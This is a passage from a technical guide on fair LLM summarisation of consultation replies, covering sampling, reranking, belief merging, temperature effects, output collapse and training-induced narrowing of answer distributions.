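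Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that states the true numbers, for example that six of the eight reviews are positive and two negative, and asks for a summary reflecting them. This prompt did better than every other on both second-order SPD and Second-Order Fairness. They treat it as an upper limit because an ordinary user doesn't know the true numbers, but an analyst who has labelled the replies and corrected the totals has a good estimate of them.

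The model can also copy the numbers into the summary, which tells readers the balance directly. Neither measure captures this benefit.

If the labeller counts 860 supporters when there are 800, even a model that follows its prompt perfectly will state the skewed count as a precise figure in its summary. The counts should therefore be corrected before they go into the prompt.

### Choosing which replies the model reads

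Another option is to give the model fewer texts. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, select a small sample whose mix matches the collection, a method known as stratified sampling. Their simplest version works as follows:

1. **Label every text.** Small classifiers assign each one a sentiment, an emotion and a topic.
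2. **Set a quota for each category.** If 15% of the texts are negative, a sample of 20 has room for three negative ones.
3. **Rank the texts by relevance**, which here means how many words from the collection's main topics they contain.
4. **Go down the ranking** and take each text unless one of its categories is already full.
5. **Summarise the sample**, with the labels attached.

Two slower versions are also designed to match the overall distribution of the classifiers' scores. The table gives averages across product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, for samples of 20. GPT-5 wrote all the summaries.

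| Selection | Match with topics of the full collection (F1) | Similarity to a summary of everything | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1,120 |
| Quotas only | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1,479 |
| Slowest version | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1,526 |

The selected samples used about 97.5% fewer tokens than the full collections. They also covered more topics than random samples, but they contained about a third more tokens, so part of that advantage may come from longer texts.

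The similarity score is a weak measure of proportion because it compares each summary with one that GPT-5 wrote after reading the full input. If reading that much text led GPT-5 to leave out a minority view, a summary that also left it out would score well.

Quotas guarantee a rare view a place in the sample only if its quota rounds to at least one. For the consultation, a sample of 20 has places for 16 supporters, three opponents and one person with another concern. A random sample of 20 would miss the third group about 36% of the time. But a category with 2% of the replies has a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the method always excludes it.

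The method also depends on its classifier. The labeller from earlier, which is biased towards "support", gives counts of 920, 75 and 5. The quotas then become 18, two and zero, which excludes every reply labelled "other".

This is less damaging than it looks if the program picks at random within each category, because the missing minority replies are still in the collection, labelled "support", and some of them get drawn from there. On average the sample would actually contain about 15.7 supporters, 3.5 opponents and 0.9 people with another concern, which is close to the true mix. But the sample is no longer guaranteed to include the third group. The chance of missing it altogether rises to about 40%, slightly higher than for a random sample.

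Marozzo and Iannicelli select texts by rank rather than at random, and their ranking favours texts that use the vocabulary of the main topics. A reply about drainage is unlikely to use that vocabulary, so 18 typical statements of support could be chosen ahead of it. Because the prompt includes the labels with the texts, an objection that is chosen may still be marked as positive.

Most current models can take all 1,000 replies as input, so sampling is mainly useful for much larger collections. For those, choosing replies at random within each category is safer than choosing them by rank, with at least two or three replies from each category. If the analyst includes extra replies from small categories, they need to state the real proportions in the prompt.

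### Settling the balance before writing

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* goes further and does not let the model that writes the summary decide the overall balance. Its method comes from belief merging, a branch of logic that combines contradictory sets of statements into one.

The researchers applied it to film reviews. Qwen2.5-72B recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing. For every possible combination of verdicts, a program then counted the aspects on which each critic would disagree, and it chose the combination with the least total disagreement. If several tied, it took their average. A language model turned each verdict into a sentence and then joined the sentences into a paragraph.

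For example, three critics judge the plot and the pacing. Ana likes only the plot, Ben likes both, and Cem likes neither.

| Candidate verdict | Ana disagrees on | Ben | Cem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plot, good pacing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Good plot, bad pacing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad plot, good pacing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bad plot, bad pacing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The second row wins. A majority vote on each aspect would give the same result, because two of the three liked the plot and two disliked the pacing. The winner always matches the majority on every aspect if the program only adds up the disagreements and no rule forbids certain combinations. In this form, belief merging is the same as majority voting, although the paper presents it as an alternative.

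The prompt for the writing model makes the problem worse because it contains only a 1 or a 0 for each aspect. A plot that 51% of critics liked gets the same 1 as a plot that all of them liked. In the consultation, the prompt would mark the verdict on the plan as positive and leave out the 150 people who opposed it.

The method nonetheless scored well. GPT-4.1 graded summaries of reviews for 914 films, with about 94 short reviews per film, on a ten-point scale. "Prevalence" is how accurately the summary reflects how common each opinion is, and "contrast" is how clearly it shows disagreement. The baseline is a single prompt containing all the reviews and an instruction to reflect the full range of opinions.

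| Model | Prevalence, prompt alone | Prevalence, merging | Contrast, prompt alone | Contrast, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 | 6.62 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 6.96 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.87 | 6.80 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.67 | 6.93 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | 6.23 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging greatly improved the two Llama models' results and made little difference to the Qwen models'. GPT-5 did worse with it, especially on contrast, presumably because the seven verdicts contain much less information than the reviews. Some of the Llama gains have nothing to do with fairness. In the printed example, both Llama models responded to the long prompt with programming instructions instead of a summary.

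The prevalence scores are also doubtful. Seven ones and zeros are not enough to determine how common each opinion is, yet summaries based on them scored nearly 7 out of 10. The grader probably gave summaries credit for getting the direction of the majority right.

The method is useful because it separates counting from writing. Its main fault can be fixed simply by having the program pass on the counts ("62 of 94 critics liked the plot, 20 did not, 12 did not mention it") instead of a verdict.

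### Picking the best of several summaries

An analyst can also have the model write several summaries and keep the best one, which is called *reranking*. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write nine summaries of one political side's articles on a topic. They then had a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, score each summary for faithfulness and coverage of the main points, and kept the one with the highest score.

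Human annotators then checked which key points each summary contained. Here, coverage is the share of the articles' key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that the articles support.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One summary, plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 |
| Model trained on its own best summaries | 0.437 | 0.724 |

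The last row shows results for Llama after it was trained on the scores to prefer its better summaries. Ri and colleagues also tried asking the model to criticise and revise its own draft, and asking three copies of it to debate. Both improved coverage slightly, but less than reranking did. Even the trained model included only about 1.7 of the 4.2 key points in an average article set, so none of these methods comes near full coverage.

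The study covers summaries of one side at a time and doesn't measure proportion. Reranking should still suit the problem, because an analyst can choose the score. For a consultation, the score could be the number of listed points that appear in the summary, or how closely the proportions in the summary match the true ones.

A weakness of this method is that the scoring model may also overlook minority views, in which case it will favour summaries that omit them. Selection also can't find a good summary if all nine leave out the drainage concern. A checklist of points that must appear is safer than a general quality score because a person can verify it.

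### A pipeline for the 1,000 replies

The steps below combine the most reliable techniques. The figures are invented and follow the running example of 800 supporters, 150 opponents and 50 people concerned about drainage.

1. **Label each reply in a separate call.** The prompt contains balanced demonstrations and allows the answer "unclear", and people settle the unclear cases. A program counts the labels. Suppose it finds 860 "support", 115 "oppose" and 25 "other".

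2. **Check the labels by hand.** People read all 140 replies labelled "oppose" or "other", and a random quarter of those labelled "support", which is 215. The 140 turn out to be right. Among the 215 are nine opponents and six people worried about drainage. Each of these stands for four, so the "support" pile probably hides about 36 opponents and 24 drainage replies. The corrected totals are 800, 151 and 49. The margin on the last figure is about ±16, so the summary should give it as "about 50". If that is too vague, people can read the other 645 replies, which at a minute each would take about 11 hours.

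3. **Look for the rest of the hidden replies.** About 45 are still in the "support" pile. A second pass can ask the model one narrow question about each reply there, such as whether it contains any objection or separate concern. People read the replies it flags and move those that are in the wrong pile.

4. **List the points in each pile separately.** The model reads the opponents' replies without the supporters' and lists every distinct point, with reply numbers and one exact quotation for each. It does the same for the other two piles, taking the supporters in batches of 50. Eight hundred supporters can't crowd out a drainage problem that is in a different prompt. The quotations preserve the force of an objection that later steps might soften.

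5. **Count the points.** The model goes through the replies again one at a time and marks which listed points each contains, and a program adds them up. People check a sample of these marks as well. One reply can contain several points, so these counts will not add up to the size of the pile.

6. **Decide how much space each group gets.** In a 250-word summary, strict proportion would give drainage about 12 words. Because the opening sentence will state the totals, a minimum of 40 words per group is reasonable. The public body should make this choice and write it down before anyone sees a draft.

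7. **Put the counts and the points in the prompt.** For example:

> Of 1,000 replies, about 800 support the plan, 150 oppose it and 50 raise a concern about drainage without taking a side. Begin with these figures. Then explain each group's main points, using at least 40 words per group and 250 words in total. Use only the points listed below, and give the number of replies for each point.

8. **Generate five summaries and check them against the list.** A program can confirm that every figure in the text matches one in the prompt. A person marks which points are missing and whether any sentence goes beyond the list. The version with the fewest faults goes forward, and someone adds any missing point by hand. A shortened version might read:

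> About 800 of the 1,000 replies supported the plan, 150 opposed it, and 50 raised a concern about drainage without taking a side. Supporters most often welcomed the new route (420 replies) and the longer hours (310). Opponents objected mainly to the cost (70) and the loss of parking (30). Respondents concerned about drainage warned that the new road surface would send rainwater towards nearby houses.

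9. **Swap the numbers as a test.** The analyst runs the same prompt once with 150 in support and 800 opposed, exchanging the counts beside the points to match. The wording should change with them. If the test version still describes a plan that respondents broadly welcomed, the model is relying on something other than the counts, and a person should write the sentences about the balance of opinion.

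10. **Have someone who read the objections approve the final text.** They should trace each sentence back to its reply numbers and read several of those replies in full. The drainage sentence deserves the closest look, since it rests on the fewest replies and an error in it is the least likely to be noticed by anyone else.

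## Drawing many outputs from the same model

The rule for picking an answer from a model's probabilities can enlarge a majority even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a prompt says that 60% of residents support a plan and 40% oppose it, then asks for one resident's answer. If the model gives "support" a probability of 0.60, the share of "support" over many calls still depends on the rule:

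| Rule | Share of "support" |
|---|---|
| Always take the most likely answer | 100% |
| Draw five answers and keep the most common | 68% |
| Draw one answer at temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| Draw one answer at temperature 1 | 60% |
| Draw one answer at temperature 2 | 55% |

The first rule is *greedy* choice, which labelling programs normally use. *Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw. If pₖ is the probability of answer k and T is the temperature, then

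share of answer k = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to zero amounts to always choosing the most probable option.

*Voting* means drawing several answers and keeping the most common one. With five draws, "Support" wins if it comes up at least three times, which happens 68% of the time. With 25 draws it wins 85% of the time, so a larger vote exaggerates the majority more.

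Lowering the temperature reduces small categories the most, proportionally. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a temperature of 0.5 produces shares of about 96%, 3.4% and 0.4%. About four in every 1,000 answers would then represent the 50 people with another concern. A temperature of 2 has the opposite effect, raising their share to 15% and cutting support to 59%.

Greedy choice is the best way to label a single text, even though it can inflate the majority class's total, as it did with the 125 vague "something has to change" replies. If 100 replies each had a 60% chance of coming from a supporter, greedy choice would label about 60 correctly, and random draws at temperature 1 only about 52 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Adding up the probabilities gives a better estimate of the total than either method.

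Majority voting can make a rare theme more or less likely to be detected. If five models each find the theme in 90% of the replies that contain it, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote detects it in 99%. If each finds it in only 40%, the vote detects it in 32%. This matters for tools like the Department for Transport's, which assign a theme only when most of their models agree.

### When the probabilities have already collapsed

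All of this assumes that the model's probabilities match the evidence. In July 2026, Jang and colleagues tested that assumption with five tasks in which the prompt stated the correct distribution:

- a fair coin
- a 70/30 split between two answers
- equal shares for the numbers 1 to 5
- five options with most of the probability on the two ends
- five options with shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

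They ran each prompt 200 times on GPT-4o at temperature 1 and measured the total variation distance from the target, which here is the share of answers that would have to change to match it. They then tried seven corrections that still asked for one answer per call and two that asked for the whole distribution.

| Prompt | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
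| Feedback giving the model's earlier results | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| The same feedback, but about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Naming the bias and asking the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step sampling with a random number | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one call | 0.03 |
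| Probabilities in one call, with a program drawing from them | 0.03 |

Only the last two worked. Naming the bias helped on the 70/30 task, where the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.125, but on the two-ended task the distance rose from 0.60 to 0.78. A distance of 0.78 means that at least 78% of the answers were options that should have been rare or absent.

In the random-number method, the model writes down the cumulative probabilities, picks a number between 0 and 1, and looks up the matching answer. On the 70/30 task, any number up to 0.70 means the first answer. GPT-4o matched every number to the correct answer, but its 200 "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it never gave the second answer.

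Raising the temperature can't correct an imbalance this large. On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o rated the first answer about 2.5 million times as likely as the second. Restoring the right proportions would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. At that setting, the first answer would still make up more than 99.9% of the draws. Stating the percentages made the imbalance worse, since the ratio was only about 670 to 1 without them.

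Five other models collapsed to different degrees. In one run of the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer in 77% of calls and Llama 3.3 70B in 83%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 each did so in at least 99%. Across all five tasks, plain requests missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 model-task combinations, while the list of 20 never missed by more than 0.05.

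The items in a list are not independent draws, however. GPT-4o put the answers in almost the same order each time, so a program that kept only the first item of each list would reproduce the collapse. The list also has to be long enough. The method failed completely with one item, but with ten it was nearly exact on all four tasks that Jang and colleagues checked.

Raising the temperature causes a further problem when the output is free text. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found acceptable next words mixed with unacceptable ones far down the models' rankings. A higher temperature makes low-ranked words more likely, so it produces more nonsense as well as more variety. Excluding unlikely words removes many acceptable ones too, and the losses compound. If each of ten steps kept 90% of the valid continuations, only about 35%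 of the valid texts would remain reachable. Labels from a short fixed list suffer less, because a program can discard anything not on the list.

### Simulating people who answer a survey

In the five tasks, the model only had to reproduce percentages given in the prompt. Simulating a survey is harder because the model has to estimate the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with those of real respondents.

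The usual method gives the model a *persona*, a short description of an imaginary respondent, and asks how that person would answer. With 100 personas per question, the combined answers missed the real distribution by 0.46 on average. A single call that asked for the distribution directly missed by 0.22, which still puts more than a fifth of the respondents under the wrong answer.

Repeated calls to the model added little variation. The researchers tested 100 pairs of a persona and a question, asking each 50 times, and for 57 pairs the answer never changed. Real people who share a persona's race, sex, age, education, income and party still disagree, so the simulated groups were too uniform. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help.

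For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. It also made the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas more like the real ones, which suggests that the variation added more than noise. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect on the average distance.

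### Verbalized sampling

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws from them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method mainly as a way to get more varied writing. It made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one text at a time did.

How a program uses the list determines whether it gets variety or correct proportions. Suppose a model gives "support" a probability of 0.80, "oppose" 0.15 and "other" 0.05. Drawing answers in proportion to those probabilities reproduces the split, while treating the three answers equally gives each a third. One version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. That may suit joke writing, but here it would exclude both support and opposition.

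Much of the gain in variety seems to come from asking for several answers at once. On a four-point scale, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the two kinds of list covered similar numbers of valid answers. With 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid ones from a plain list and 84% from a list with probabilities, while Llama 8B covered 89% and 90%.

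The probabilities a model states are more useful if they are accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, and the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. When asked directly for a state, the model repeatedly named California and Texas. But how often people write about a state is a poor guide to most things a survey would measure. On 40 more such questions, the researchers counted how often each answer appeared but did not score the stated probabilities.

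Later tests of the stated figures disagree:

- *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models with human data on nine behavioural tasks. Most general-purpose models came closer when they stated the distribution than when a program sampled them repeatedly. Models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.
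- *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities overconfident, and repeated sampling gave better ones. For GPT-5.4-nano, sampling was the more overconfident method.
- *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking for a full distribution made probabilities more accurate on several question sets but less accurate for one small model on olympiad mathematics.

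The last two concern how sure a model should be of an answer or an action, which differs from how a population divides. A model could be good at judging one and bad at judging the other.

Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how travellers would divide among 300 US airports. Each model's leading destinations stabilised within a few calls, but the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller profiles. The study had no human data, so it could not show which version, if either, was accurate. An analyst who asked only one of these models twenty times would see a stable answer and might trust it too much.

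### The answers that most models share

Switching models does not always add variety. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of all the answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

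There is no base rate for the right share of oaks, so Parikh compared the models with people. An earlier psychological study had asked Americans to list members of various categories, and 20 of those categories matched the census.

| | Models | People's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" among trees | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" among fruits | 0.4% | 14% |

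The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The clear exception was countries, where 66% of people named the United States and the models almost never did.

The comparison is inexact because the people were US students in about 2004 who wrote whole lists, while the models gave one word. A more varied group of people would be a better benchmark. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models. But when Parikh counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer still took 75% of the votes, against 34% for people.

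Word frequency explains little of this. Parikh estimated that if the models drew words in proportion to how often they appear in ordinary text, their favourite answer would make up 12% of responses on average, but it made up 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only four of 828 answers about vegetables were "potato".

Asking for something unusual mostly changes which answer comes up most often. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. A developer who generates artificial consultation replies by asking for "a less common objection" may get the same one hundreds of times.

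Parikh also repeated the census prompts with the temperature set to zero, which should have reduced the variation. This made no real difference for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Anyone who relies on temperature should check that the service applies it.

### How training narrows the answers

Jang and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. The average distance from the stated target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. More training on predicting text did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on computer code had an average distance of 0.17.

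Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. If training rewards typical text, the result resembles a lower temperature:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ greater than 1

This holds among answers that are otherwise equally good. If γ is 2, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 69%, the same as at a temperature of 0.5.

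Much of the narrowing happens before training uses raters' preferences, so those preferences can't be the whole cause. The first step of instruction tuning is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the one-word test, this step raised the share of the field's favourite answers from 23% to 54% for OLMo 3.1 32B, and the later steps added only about three points. In Zhang and colleagues' own results on poems, variety similarly fell from 45% to 21% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 11% after training on preferences. The stages mattered more equally in Jang and colleagues' sampling tasks, perhaps because following a stated distribution is a different skill from naming a tree.

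Reinforcement learning can narrow the answers further. In the kind that Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied, a model attempts a problem several times and a program rewards every correct attempt equally. Suppose one correct solution has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. In ten attempts, the first comes up about six times and the second three times, so the first gets about twice as much reinforcement. Its lead then grows, and it comes up even more often in the next round. For two correct solutions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the researchers derive

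expected change in log(p₁/p₂) = η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the size of each training step, A is the advantage given to a correct attempt, and K is the number of attempts. The change is positive whenever the first solution starts ahead, and it grows with the lead. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than one in ten batches of ten attempts, so it gets almost no reinforcement and tends to disappear.

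In a small artificial test with three correct answers, nearly all the probability ended up on the answer that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, the answer that ended up with most of the probability was random. The researchers' remedy penalises favouring some correct solutions over others. On mathematics problems, it raised by up to ten percentage points the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct.

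The study is good evidence that an algorithm can turn a small lead into a near monopoly without being rewarded for it, but it did not test whether models trained this way over-count the majority class when they label text. The remedy aims for equal shares, which would be the wrong target for a consultation that split 80/15/5.

Training can also improve sampling. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models on artificial prompts that called for draws from mathematical distributions. The models' draws became substantially more accurate, even for kinds of distribution not in the training prompts.

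### Telling a learned default from evidence in the prompt

"Oak" is a default from training, because the prompt contains nothing that favours it. A simulated resident who always supports the plan is harder to diagnose, since the prompt may have stated that most residents do. Jang and colleagues separated the two causes by removing the percentages and then reversing them. These are GPT-4o's answers over 200 calls:

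| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| No percentages | 200 | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 200 | 0 |
| A 30%, B 70% | 0 | 200 |

The first two rows suggest a fixed preference for A. The third shows that the percentages could override it, so GPT-4o did use the evidence to choose its answer. However, it did not give the other answer in the remaining 30% of calls. The comparison of models before and after instruction tuning suggests that training is a main reason.

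Majority label bias works differently, because lopsided demonstrations change which answer the model is most likely to give for a text. Changing the demonstrations, or which replies enter the prompt, can correct misleading evidence but won't make a collapsed model produce the right mix of answers. Drawing answers outside the model fixes the mix, provided the analyst has first corrected the counts behind the percentages.

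### Which method to use

| What the analyst needs | Method | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The best label for one text | Take the most likely answer | The labels will be read one by one and the totals corrected separately |
| Many outputs in known proportions | Draw outside the model | The percentages come from real data |
| An estimate of how a population divides | Ask for a distribution | A human sample on similar questions shows how far off the model tends to be |
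| A range of ideas or arguments | Ask for a list | Nobody will treat the frequencies as shares |
| A check on how stable an answer is | Sample repeatedly | The analyst treats agreement as consistency, not accuracy |

In a real consultation, the distribution can be counted from the replies, so a model doesn't need to guess it. Simulation is more useful for producing test material, such as 1,000 artificial replies for trying out a labelling tool. The safest method is to have a program choose the position each reply takes and the model write only the text. Random draws from the 80/15/5 split would usually produce between 36 and 64 replies with another concern. If the test needs exactly 50, the program can use fixed quotas.

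The text itself can still reflect the model's default. If a model is told to "raise another concern" in fifty replies, all fifty may be about traffic. The program should therefore also assign the concern, the tone and the length, preferably from a list that people have written.

When each artificial respondent has several traits, drawing each trait separately destroys the links between them. If older residents object more often, independent draws for age and opinion will lose that pattern even though both totals are right. Drawing whole combinations of traits from real records avoids this problem. Models can also lose such links. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used the small model Phi-3 to simulate ten demographic groups on 193 survey questions, with 500 draws per question. Fine-tuning on text written by each group brought the answer shares closer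 to the real ones than personas did. Personas were slightly better at reproducing which answers went together, but neither method came close on that measure.

Repeated sampling is a sound way to produce a distribution only if the model has passed a test on a known distribution. A simple test is to state a 70/30 split between two answers and make 200 separate calls with the same settings as the real task. A faithful sampler should give the first answer between about 127 and 153 times. The analyst should then reverse the percentages and repeat the test, because a model with a fixed preference for the first answer could pass the first test by luck.
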